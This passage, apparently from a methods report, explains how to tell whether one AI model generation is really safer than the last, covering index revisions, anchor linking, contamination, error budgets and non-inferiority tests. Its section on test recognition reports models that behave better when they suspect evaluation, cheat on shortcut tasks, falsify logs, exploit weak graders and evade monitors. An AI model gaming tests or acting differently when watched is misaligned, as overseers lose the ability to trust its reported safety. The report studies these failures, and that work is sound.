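| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 57 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 55 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | – | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 47 |

Neither Fable 5.1 nor Astra changed in that time, yet Fable's lead shrank from five points to two and then disappeared.

Comparisons between generations also changed. Fable 5 scored 60 when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced v4.1, and Artificial Analysis gave its successor 53 on v4.3. A reader comparing the two announcements would conclude that the newer model was seven points worse, but it is three points better when both are scored on v4.3. Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was four points on v4.2, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and six on v4.3. Rounding may account for some of that growth. Another likely cause is a harder coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra leads Sol by 19.2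 points. The test has a weight of 10%, so it contributes 1.9 of the six points.

Artificial Analysis had sound reasons for the changes. It dropped one benchmark in June and another in September because they were saturated. It replaced some judge models after their developers withdrew them, and it gave a coding test a longer time limit so that slow but correct programs would pass. Each change improved the current version but made its scores less comparable with earlier ones. The company writes that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches, until it judged that frontier models were advancing too quickly to wait. The same trade-off applies to safety composites. HELM Safety has already changed its set of HarmBench items, and the Safety Index is due to cover more harms.

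Between v4.1 and v4.3, Astra lost 8 points, Fable 5 lost 10 and Fable 5.1 lost 13, so subtracting a constant from the old scores would not make them comparable with the new ones.

### Putting two editions on one scale

The most reliable remedy is to rerun the old model on the new test. Suppose Old scored 0.932 on the previous edition, and New scores 0.918 on a new edition with harder harmful requests. If Old scores 0.900 on the new edition, New is ahead by 0.018. When only the grading has changed, the tester can regrade stored responses instead of collecting new ones. In November, Artificial Analysis regraded all models on CritPt v2, a physics test, after the test's makers improved the grading.

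Rerunning works only if the developer still offers Old and has not altered it. To detect alterations, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues devised a "response fingerprint", which compares a model's responses to 500 chosen items with responses on file, allowing for the usual variation between runs. When they retested 16 endpoints, the method identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Matching scores would be much weaker evidence that a model is unchanged. In the study, a 40-item ability test could not tell apart the models in 41 pairs on any benchmark, yet the typical pair had different results on 1,052 items.

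If Old is no longer available, the tester can use anchor items, which keep the same wording, settings and judge in both editions of the test. Comparing Old and New on the anchors alone is simple but imprecise if there are few of them. Item response theory makes better use of the anchors because it can put models that answered different items on one scale of ability.

Each IRT fit usually sets the average model in its group to an ability of zero. If the second edition's group contains safer models, the same anchor will seem easier there, so its estimated difficulty will be lower. The tester can use this to link the scales:

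1. Fit each edition separately, which gives every anchor two difficulties.
2. Subtract each anchor's second difficulty from its first and average the differences.
3. Add this average to every ability measured on the second edition.

Here is an example with five invented anchors:

| Anchor | Difficulty, first edition | Difficulty, second edition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0.5 |
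| B | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| E | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

Suppose Old had an ability of 0.60 on the first edition and New has 0.40 on the second. On the first edition's scale, New's ability is 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90, which is 0.30 above Old's, so New comes out safer even though its unadjusted ability is lower. The anchors' difficulties are about equally spread out in both editions, with standard deviations of 0.97 and 0.96, so the tester doesn't also have to stretch one scale to match the other.

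The shift of 0.5 is itself an estimate, since five other anchors would have given a slightly different one. Its standard error, the linking error, is roughly

SE(link) = s / √k,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and k the number of anchors. Here it is 0.212 / √5 = 0.095. If each model's ability has a standard error of 0.10, the standard error of the gain is

SE(gain) = √(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.095²) = 0.170.

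The margin of error is 0.33, so the gain of 0.30 is not established. Without the linking error, the margin would have been 0.28 and the gain would have seemed significant. More new items would reduce the two errors of 0.10 but not the linking error. Reducing the linking error requires more anchors, and with 20 anchors and the same scatter, the margin would be 0.29. Linking errors also build up over successive editions, so four links of this quality would have a combined linking error of 0.19.

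Anchor prompts can also distort the comparison if they leak into newer models' training data. Anchor C became easier by 0.8, more than any other anchor. If a leak caused this, the tester should drop C, which would make the shift 0.425 and New's gain 0.225. But if all five anchors had leaked equally, none would stand out, and the link would count the leak as a real improvement.

Anchors also need stable parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. If a tester picks as anchors the items that discriminated best in a single fit, many of them will therefore discriminate less well in another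 set of models. Because safety benchmarks measure at least two traits, the tester should also link refusal strictness and truthfulness separately, each with its own anchors.

Finally, a tester can run every current model on both the old and the new test for one edition and publish both sets of results. Readers can then see which models gained or lost from the redesign. This requires extra testing, but only once per redesign.

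### Training towards the test

Contamination can raise a score while every item stays the same. A test of harmful requests has no answer key to memorise, but a model trained on its prompts can learn to refuse those particular ones. If a share c of the items has leaked and the model passes all of those, its measured pass rate is

c + (1 − c) × p,

where p is its pass rate on unfamiliar items. In the worked example, suppose New is no safer than Old on unfamiliar harmful requests, with p = 0.80, and that a fifth of the 400 requests have leaked. New then scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.84, which is exactly the score in the table.

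Outsiders seldom know what is in a model's training data. They can look for leaks by comparing the model's gain on public items with its gain on private ones, but this takes many items. With 400 items of each kind and a correlation of 0.5 between the generations' results, the difference between the two gains has a margin of error of 5.3 points. Even if leaked prompts accounted for New's whole four-point gain, the comparison would probably not detect it. Reducing the margin to four points would take about 700 items of each kind.

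Developers can also improve a score without the test leaking, by training on prompts that resemble it. Whether this counts as gaming depends on how far the improvement carries over to other situations. In one favourable case, OpenAI turned failures of a long-running agent into adversarial evaluations and reports that a model that improved on them also behaved more safely in production. OpenAI was assessing its own model, but testing on past incidents and then checking real use is the right way to show that training has carried over.

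In an earlier post on models' reasoning about how they are graded, OpenAI describes how the same practice can go wrong. Developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into evaluations and then improve the model against them. If a model misbehaves only when it expects nobody to notice, developers correct the cases they caught and leave the rest. Two generations could then differ mainly in how much of their misbehaviour the tests can detect.

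Private items protect against leaks and make it harder to train on near copies. In September, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of evaluations with private questions or answers from 20% to 40% of the Intelligence Index, and then to 45%, to prevent gaming. This protection is limited because testers normally have to send the prompts to the developer's servers to test a proprietary model.

Keeping a benchmark private stops outsiders from checking it. Stewart and colleagues could find several traits in HarmBench, and Land and Bikel could find wrong labels in other benchmarks, only because they had item-level data. A private benchmark may have the same flaws, and readers have to trust its owner to find them. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing a sample of items or releasing old items when they retire them.

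Companies could also let outside assessors examine evidence that they would not publish. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a six-week project in which staff from the research organisation Transluce work at OpenAI's offices. They are to review the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment evaluations and report to both the company and the public. One team working for six weeks cannot replace open scrutiny of every test item.

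### When newer models recognise a test

A realistic test is meant to make a model behave as if it were doing real work, but the model may notice that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, discusses this problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says that models get better at noticing tests with each generation. More capable models more easily spot inconsistent tool outputs, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. A scenario that looked realistic to Old may therefore look artificial to New.

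Researchers usually measure a model's evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers and counting how often it mentions a test. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of alignment-test runs with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% while it trained its o3 model for capability, before any safety training. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Neo Research had measured Chinese models going from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among those Chinese models.

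A rise in recognition can bias a comparison even if the items, judge and settings are identical. Let r be the share of items on which a model recognises the test:

measured failure rate = r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose both Old and New fail 2% of the time when they recognise a test and 10% when they don't. Old recognises 10% of the items and New 40%:

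Old: 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 10% = 9.2%
New: 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 10% = 6.8%

New's measured failure rate is 2.4 points lower, but if neither model suspects a test in ordinary use, both fail 10% of the time in ordinary use. With 5,000 separate items per model, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points, so the false improvement would be highly statistically significant. In general, the bias in the measured change equals the increase in how often models recognize the test, multiplied by the effect of recognition on the failure rate. The bias is negligible only if one of these two factors is close to zero.

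Researchers have looked for that difference by changing how strongly a model perceives a test. Anthropic identified internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become more active during alignment training, several of them linked to fake or suspicious content. When it suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which moved its results towards those of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4 (*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI). Some of the newer model's measured advantage may therefore have come from recognising the tests. The experiment does not show how much, because suppressing a feature can also affect a model in other ways.

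*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simpler experiment. Two generations of Claude Fable received a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Share of runs with the shortcut | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
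| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

The newer model cheated less in both conditions, but a single sentence doubled its advantage. On a wider benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But peralice found that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. This suggests the improvement was partly specific to recognisable traps. The work took a couple of days, the table covers only one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

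Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI test of whether agents respect warnings and how they behaved in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

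The explanation seems to be what a model thinks the test is for. Infobae reports that agents that correctly guessed they should respect the warning succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, and so had reason to distrust the warning, succeeded in only 22.8%. To test whether these beliefs caused the difference, Hsu and Arnesen changed the prompt. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it an incorrect one substantially lowered it.

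This may help to reconcile the study with the experiment on Fable 5.2, since the line added in that experiment hinted at the test's purpose as well as revealing that it was a test. The models also came from different developers. In comparisons between generations, the bias can therefore favour either generation. If New guessed the wrong purpose instead of the right one in an extra 10% of attempts, its score would fall by about four points, given the success rates above, even if its behaviour in real use had not changed. Hsu and Arnesen's test and production cases match only approximately, and six models are too few to say how common such gaps are.

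Recording how often each model mentions being tested can't reliably correct for recognition, because a model can suspect a test without writing so. In one scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, OpenAI found that the share of runs in which o3 reasoned about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% after capability training to 2.7% in the released model, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing the reasoning down, and OpenAI could not yet tell which. Comparing only the runs that don't mention a test can also mislead, because the two models will recognise different items, and the items left for each may differ in difficulty.

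Item response theory can detect some cases of models acting more cautiously under test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible on every item or only on some. They looked for unlikely patterns, such as passing hard items while failing easy ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, this check caught at least 90% of the runs with selective caution but only 35% of those with uniform caution. Comparing a model with its own earlier ability estimate caught 84% of the uniform cases. That comparison can't show whether New is safer than Old, because New has no earlier estimate and a real improvement would also raise its ability above Old's. The models in the study were also following instructions, and one trained to hide its caution might be harder to catch.

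A more direct approach is to make the test resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI uses real conversations, with identifying details removed, to test how a candidate model would respond. Agents can still notice that they are being tested if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. OpenAI acknowledges that the conversations are private and that developers usually can't share them, so outside testers generally can't copy the method. As a result, outsiders often have the most difficulty checking the tests that models are least likely to recognise.

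OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, Sol. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* accepts the claims that Astra's practical behaviour improved relative to Sol. But it doubts that higher scores establish better alignment, because Astra is highly aware of tests and good at evading monitors. It asks developers who mean "better on the evals" to say so.

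### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety scores tend to improve simply because a model becomes more capable. A model that knows more will state fewer falsehoods, and one that follows instructions better will obey more safety rules. To test how common this is, *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) correlated many language models' results on safety benchmarks with a single capability score for each model. This score was a weighted average of results on standard capability tests, with the weights chosen to best capture the differences between models.

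Ren and colleagues found that scores on several benchmarks presented as measures of safety, including TruthfulQA and a test of moral judgement called ETHICS, rose strongly with capability. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise in the same way, and safety scores based on a lack of dangerous knowledge fell as models became more capable. They called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and argued that safety research should pursue goals that are separable from general capability. Their correlations come from models that are now several generations old, so they don't show the exact size of the effect today.

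Later results also vary by type of test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between truthfulness and refusal strictness. This is consistent with capability driving only truthfulness, though they did not include a measure of capability. OpenAI came closer to a direct test by following o3 through a stage of training that aimed only at capability. In many of the alignment scenarios, the rate of misconduct rose or stayed similarly high, so for this kind of behaviour at least, the model did not become safer by default as it became more capable.

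Whether a score counts as capability or safety is partly a matter of choice. Artificial Analysis gives 5% of its Intelligence Index to avoiding hallucinations, while OpenAI reports hallucinations in its safety documents. Another 5% comes from AutomationBench-AA, which gives an agent no credit for a task if it breaks a safeguard rule. The index would therefore correlate with a safety composite partly because both reward the same behaviour.

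A tester can estimate how much of a gain goes with capability by fitting a line through the results of earlier models. Suppose truthfulness rises by 0.02 for every ten points of a capability index. If New is eight points more capable than Old, the line predicts a gain of 0.016. If its truthfulness has risen by 0.03, the gain is 0.014 more than predicted. But if earlier models typically fell 0.02 above or below the line, a difference of this size is within the usual variation. Developers have also improved both capability and safety training over time, so some of the gain predicted from capability may be the result of safety work.

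One can argue against making such a correction at all, on the grounds that a safety gain produced by capability is still a gain. A patient who gets correct medical advice from New is better off whether the improvement came from safety training or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned with which research deserves credit and funding, and the cause of a gain matters for that question. Someone deciding whether to replace Old with New has much less reason to subtract the part of the gain that capability explains.

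The cause of a safety gain still matters to a buyer if greater capability also makes failures worse. A rough measure of expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by the average harm per failure. If New fails on half as many harmful requests as Old, but each failure is three times as useful to an attacker, expected harm rises by 50%. The pass rate reflects only the drop in failures. The problem is smaller for truthfulness, because more knowledge directly reduces the errors that the benchmark counts, although users may also check a more capable model's answers less often.

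## How large a change should count as an improvement

New's composite score is 0.012 higher than Old's. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on two thresholds: the smallest change that measurement error would rarely produce, and the smallest change that would matter to somebody.

### Detectable changes and important changes

Medical researchers use both thresholds to interpret questionnaires about patients' health. de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, define the smallest detectable change as

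SDC = 1.96 × √2 × SE,

where SE is the standard error of one score. The √2 comes from the two scores in a change, each with its own error. The formula assumes that the two errors are equally large and independent. For Old and New it gives 0.014, the same as the earlier margin of error for separate test items. Shared items with a correlation of 0.5 reduce it to 0.010.

Medical researchers estimate the standard error by questioning patients twice while their condition is stable. *Responsiveness and minimal important change*, a study of a questionnaire for people with shoulder pain, used two measurements from before treatment began. A tester can do the same by scoring one unchanged model twice, using new test items the second time so that the estimate includes sampling error.

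de Vet and colleagues recommend setting the smallest important change with an anchor, an outside criterion such as the patient's own verdict, since statistics can't determine it. Researchers ask patients whether they feel better, then measure how much the scores changed among those who feel slightly better. The threshold was close to one standard error of measurement in studies that counted "a little" or "somewhat" better as important, and around 2.5 standard errors in studies that required a larger improvement. It also depends on whether patients or clinicians judge the change and on how ill the patients were to begin with.

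Some researchers have instead looked for a universal threshold, such as half a standard deviation. De Vet and colleagues argue that such rules describe what people can detect, not what they find important. The two are still easy to confuse, and *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments*, a review of the terminology, quotes researchers who complain about this.

Educational testing uses the same standard error of measurement, which equals SD × √(1 − R), where SD is the spread of pupils' scores and R is the reliability of the test. With a spread of 100 points and a reliability of 0.91, the standard error is 30 points, and a change in a pupil's score is detectable only if it is at least 83 points. Whether a change is important is again a judgement. Panels of teachers decide what a pass requires, and researchers often compare a gain with what pupils typically learn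 in a year.

A natural way to set the threshold for improvement in a safety score is to tie it to a decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises choosing the smallest change that would alter the decision, "not the difference you hope to report". *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) set such a threshold before testing whether an added safety layer helped chatbots escalate risky conversations properly. Its minimum meaningful effect was a Cohen's h of 0.20, a measure of the distance between two proportions, and detecting it required 197 conversations per model. An h of 0.20 corresponds to a rise from 50% to 60%, from 80% to 87%, or from 98% to 99.8%. The required rise is smaller near the top of the scale, where each percentage point matters more. A developer with enough incident data could instead base the threshold on how large a score change has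 accompanied a real fall in incidents.

A claimed improvement should be both statistically significant and large enough to matter, because a very large test can detect trivial gains and a small test can show large gains by chance. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, applied both thresholds to individual items from three capability benchmarks. They ran 900 items on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with 50 runs per item on each model, and counted an item as changed only if its pass rate moved by a statistically significant amount of at least 20 points. When they shuffled the model labels at random 1,000 times, the rule produced almost no false changes. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points, even though 8.3% of the items became reliably worse.

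Whether a reader can detect a change also depends on how much testing they can do. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran three coding agents on two versions of the model GLM-5.3. Over all the runs, the larger version led by 7.1 standard errors, so the difference was almost certainly real. But someone who ran each version once would have seen the smaller one score higher 28% of the time.

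In medicine, *Minimal Clinically Important Difference of Scales Reported in Stroke Trials* states that a valid important difference should be at least as large as the smallest change the test can detect. If the smallest change that matters is 0.010 and the smallest detectable change is 0.016, the remedy is a better test. Raising the important difference to 0.016 would leave the test still unable to detect some changes that matter.

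### One budget for all the errors

The standard error in the formula has to include every source of random error, or the threshold will be too low. If the sources are independent, their variances add:

SE(change) = √(SE(items)² + SE(clusters)² + SE(runs and judges)² + SE(linking)²).

Each term here is already an error in the difference between the two models, so the smallest detectable change is 1.96 × SE(change). The terms in the worked example come from the assumptions made so far: a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, bias questions built from 20 templates, and run-and-judge shifts with a standard deviation of 0.005.

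| Source of error | Standard error of the change | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Items and single responses, paired | 0.0052 | 40% |
| Templates in the bias questions | 0.0041 | 24% |
| Runs and judges | 0.0050 | 36% |
| Linking | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 0.0083 | 100% |

The smallest detectable change is therefore 1.96 × 0.0083 = 0.016. Linking adds no error because Old and New were tested on the same edition. If Old were no longer available and the tester had to link two editions, with a linking error of 0.005, the threshold would rise to 0.019.

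Published gains often look too small to detect reliably. *Ask Which, Not How Good* calculated the smallest detectable difference for each of four sets of prompts on which language models grade answers from 0 to 5. These differences ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median of 60 improvements in published papers was 0.28. The panel of judges included a deliberately weak one, which raises the detectable differences, and the judges rated general quality, not safety. In the same study, judges disagreed far less when each compared two answers directly, but an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first.

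The tester can subtract the largest plausible bias from the gain, since systematic errors don't belong under the square root. If up to 5% of the harmful requests had leaked into New's training data, the leak could have raised its pass rate on harmful requests by 0.01 and its composite score by 0.002. New's gain would then be 0.010 in the worst case.

### No component may get much worse

A composite score can rise while one of its components gets dangerously worse. If New had gained 0.11 on harmful requests and lost 0.05 on the basic prompts, its composite would still have risen by 0.012, but its failure rate on the basic prompts, which every model should refuse, would have risen from 2% to 7%. The rule must therefore also require that no component worsen by more than a stated margin.

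Medical researchers check this kind of condition with a non-inferiority test. They fix a margin Δ, the largest loss they would accept, and ask whether the data rule out a larger one:

change − 1.645 × SE(change) > −Δ.

New's over-refusal score fell by 0.01, with a standard error of 0.011 once run-and-judge error is included. The lower bound on the change is therefore −0.01 − 1.645 × 0.011 = −0.028. The factor is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the test only checks whether New is worse. Since the loss could be as large as 2.8 points, New passes if the allowed margin is three points but fails if it is two.

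An equivalence test checks whether a change is smaller than Δ in both directions. It passes if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) used this test to check whether speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up a model's output, affects the model's safety. With a margin of three points, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The other two were capability tests with a measured difference of exactly zero, and the paper attributes their failure to a weakness of the interval formula near perfect scores.

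In ordinary significance testing, a small test favors the developer, because a real loss will probably not reach significance. Non-inferiority testing removes that advantage, because the developer can't claim that nothing got worse until the results rule out a loss. A small test's confidence interval is too wide to do that, so the developer has to test more.

Testers should fix the margin in advance because the result depends on it. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether compressed coding models perform nearly as well as the highest-precision versions. The paper acknowledges that its three-point margin was "chosen after seeing the data". After correction for multiple tests, two of its three reported p-values were 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05, so a slightly wider margin would have changed both results. *Stress-Testing Efficient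 Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) sets no universal margin, because the acceptable change in accuracy or fairness depends on the application. Testers should therefore set a separate margin for each benchmark rather than leave margins out. A three-point loss might be a nuisance on over-refusal, but it would more than double the failures on the basic prompts.

Losses within the margin can also accumulate. If the test allows each generation to score up to three points below the last, five generations can lose a total of 15 points without failing. Developers can prevent this by also comparing each new model with a fixed earlier one.

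Finally, the condition applies only to the kinds of request the benchmark includes. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves that if a benchmark has no items in some range of difficulty, a change confined to that range does not affect the distribution of results. A benchmark of very easy and very hard requests could therefore miss a decline in safety on moderately disguised ones, however many items it had.

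### Seventeen chances to be wrong

A 5% error rate applies to one comparison. With 17 independent benchmarks, the number on Gray Swan's tracker, and no true change on any of them, the chance of at least one apparent change is

1 − 0.95¹⁷ = 58%.

The chance of at least one apparent improvement is 35%. Benchmarks that measure similar things have correlated errors, which lowers these figures somewhat.

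Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the smallest has to be below 0.05 / m, the next below 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on, and the tester stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among all findings. The tester finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k / m, and accepts the comparisons with the k smallest p-values.

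Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented comparison on 17 benchmarks, where the other 12 are all above 0.05:

| Order | p-value | Holm's limit | False-discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0031 | 0.0059 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0033 | 0.0088 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.0036 | 0.0118 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0038 | 0.0147 |

Without correction, the developer could claim five changes. Holm's method leaves one and the false-discovery method four.

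Holm's method suits a public claim about a particular benchmark, because a single false claim does damage. The false-discovery method suits a search for possible problems that people will check afterwards. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses it for this purpose. One language model proposes behavioural differences between two others, and a blinded test on fresh data checks each proposal.

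No correction works if the developer runs 17 comparisons and publishes only the best, because readers can't know about the other 16. Even if nothing had changed, the best of 17 independent results would show a gain of about 1.8 standard errors on average. The developer can avoid this problem by naming one primary score before the test, and can still report the rest as secondary results.

Selection also inflates scores through regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme the next time. If a developer tested ten equally safe versions of New on the same items and released the best, luck would inflate its composite by about 0.005 on average. Looking for progress on the benchmark where Old did unusually badly creates a similar problem. Part of Old's bad result was probably bad luck, so a successor would tend to do better on fresh items even if nothing had changed.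 In both cases the remedy is to score the chosen model again on items that played no part in the choice.

### Improvement compared with what

A change is usually compared with zero, but a critique of an index in another field shows how this can mislead. The Corruption Risk Forecast classifies about 120 countries as improving, stationary or declining. One of its five indicators, e-citizenship, relies on the share of people with fixed broadband. The index counts a change as significant if it is more than one standard deviation from zero. According to the critique, published on the FCPA Blog, 99 of 120 countries had significantly improved by this measure and none had significantly declined. The 99 included Burkina Faso, where coverage had not changed, and Burundi, where it had risen by 0.04 points. The average rise was 8.8 points.

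The critic, who leads research for a competing index, recommends measuring each change against the average change. That would separate the countries better, but it would redefine improvement as improving more than average. A country whose coverage rose by four points did improve, even though most others improved more. The stronger objection is that the index's threshold counts very small changes as improvements. A threshold based on measurement error and a smallest important change would exclude Burundi without redefining improvement.

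For model generations, the right reference depends on the claim:

- "New is safer than Old" calls for a comparison with zero.
- "This developer is making faster progress than others" calls for a comparison with the average change. If other models' successors gained 0.020 on the same test, New fell behind by 0.008 although its score rose.
- "New is safe enough" calls for a fixed requirement, and Old's score is irrelevant to it.

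Comparing with the average also removes effects common to all models, such as a leaked benchmark that every developer trained on. But if the average got worse by 0.02 and New by only 0.01, New would appear to have improved. A fixed requirement avoids this, provided the tester applies it to the confidence bound. Suppose the requirement is at most 1% failures on basic prompts. New failed 1 of 100 prompts, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 5.4%, so the tester can't conclude that New meets the requirement.

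### The verdict on New

The whole rule has four conditions:

1. Both models took the same test under the same conditions, or the tester has linked the editions and included the linking error.
2. The gain, less any plausible bias, exceeds the smallest detectable change.
3. The gain is at least as large as the smallest important change, fixed in advance.
4. Every component passes a non-inferiority test with its own margin, also fixed in advance.

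Suppose the developer had decided beforehand that a gain of 0.010 would justify asking customers to switch. That equals one point on all five benchmarks or five points on one. New's gain of 0.012 is above that threshold, so it meets the third condition. It doesn't meet the second, because it is below the smallest detectable change of 0.016. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.004 to 0.028.

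For the fourth condition, suppose that run-and-judge shifts affect all five benchmarks alike and that the developer chose these margins:

| Benchmark | Change | Lower bound | Margin | Larger loss ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | +0.04 | +0.007 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Basic safety | +0.01 | −0.012 | 0.01 | No |
| Red-team dialogues | +0.01 | −0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Over-refusal | −0.01 | −0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
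| Bias questions | +0.01 | −0.026 | 0.02 | No |

Over-refusal passes, although it is the only benchmark on which New did worse. New did better on the bias questions and the basic prompts, but both fail. The bias questions use only 20 templates, which provide too little information, and there are too few basic prompts. Even if New had passed every basic prompt that Old passed, the rule of three would still allow for losses on up to 3% of similar prompts. Ruling out a loss of more than one point this way takes about 300 prompts without a single loss.

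The developer has not established an improvement. It has not shown that the models are equally safe either, since the 90% interval for the composite, from −0.002 to 0.026, extends well beyond 0.010. The result is inconclusive, to use one of the four labels that Xu and Wu give to items (the others are improved, regressed and practically equivalent).

On harmful requests alone, the gain of 0.040 just exceeds the smallest detectable change of 0.039. The developer could have claimed a detectable gain there if it had named harmful requests as its primary score beforehand. If it picks them afterwards as the best of five results, Holm's method requires a p-value below 0.01, and the actual p-value is 0.044.

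The smallest detectable change would fall to 0.011 if each bias question had its own template and the developer halved the run-and-judge error, for example by averaging over more judges.

### How strict the rule should be

A strict test can miss real gains. If New's true gain is 0.012, a test with this error budget will detect it only about 30% of the time. Developers often improve models in small steps, and a rule that misses most of them could discourage work that adds up. A wide equivalence margin can also hide harm. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for factors that sway language models' decisions without appearing in their stated reasoning. The biases it found had a median size of 3.1 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. With a three-point margin, a tester would call nearly half of them negligible.

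The argument for a strict threshold is that a false claim of safety is hard to take back once customers have switched. Small tests also produce false alarms. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, found that refusals of harmful requests fell by 10 points on a set of ten prompts. That would have supported earlier reports that such training erodes safety, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts. *Phantom Gains* concludes only that any change is smaller than about 11 points, which leaves open whether the training did any harm.

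Part of the dispute goes away if developers report the interval instead of only a verdict, because a small gain then stays visible. They can also compare across several generations. Three true gains of 0.010 may each go undetected, but together they amount to 0.030, well above the threshold of 0.016. Small losses add up in the same way, but by the third generation people have already been using the worse models.

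This delay is the main argument for setting a lower bar for deterioration than for improvement. If New is truly worse than Old by 0.010, a test with the usual bar of 1.96 standard errors detects the loss about 22% of the time. Lowering the bar to 1.28 standard errors raises the detection rate to about 47%, but it also raises the false alarm rate from 2.5% to 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm across 17 independent benchmarks would be 83%.

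A lower bar is therefore useful for triggering more testing, but crossing it doesn't prove a decline. Suppose each alarm leads to a second test on fresh items, with half the standard error and the same low bar. Together, the two tests would detect a true loss of 0.010 about 40% of the time and give false alarms for only 1% of harmless updates. Both rates are better than with the usual bar, but about one in ten harmless updates would need the larger second test.

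Some medical results run in the opposite direction. De Vet and colleagues cite studies in which patients needed a larger change in score to feel worse than to feel better. In *Measuring health-related quality of life in chronic headache*, the smallest detectable change for an individual was 15 to 21 points for improvement but 26 to 28 for deterioration. These figures don't refute the proposal for AI models, because they describe how patients perceive change and how consistently they answer, while the proposal concerns the relative harm of two mistakes. They do suggest estimating error separately for models that got better and models that got worse, instead of assuming it is the same.

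### What official guidance and BenchRisk ask for

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI models comes closest to an official rule. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold. The developer foresees no materially different risk scenario, the model's benchmark scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's "within a negligible margin of error", and no known difference between the models is likely to raise the risk materially. Lower scores count as safer because the benchmarks apparently measure dangerous or general capabilities. An unofficial web edition, *Code of Practice* (2025), states this explicitly, but the official text, which it treats as authoritative, does not.

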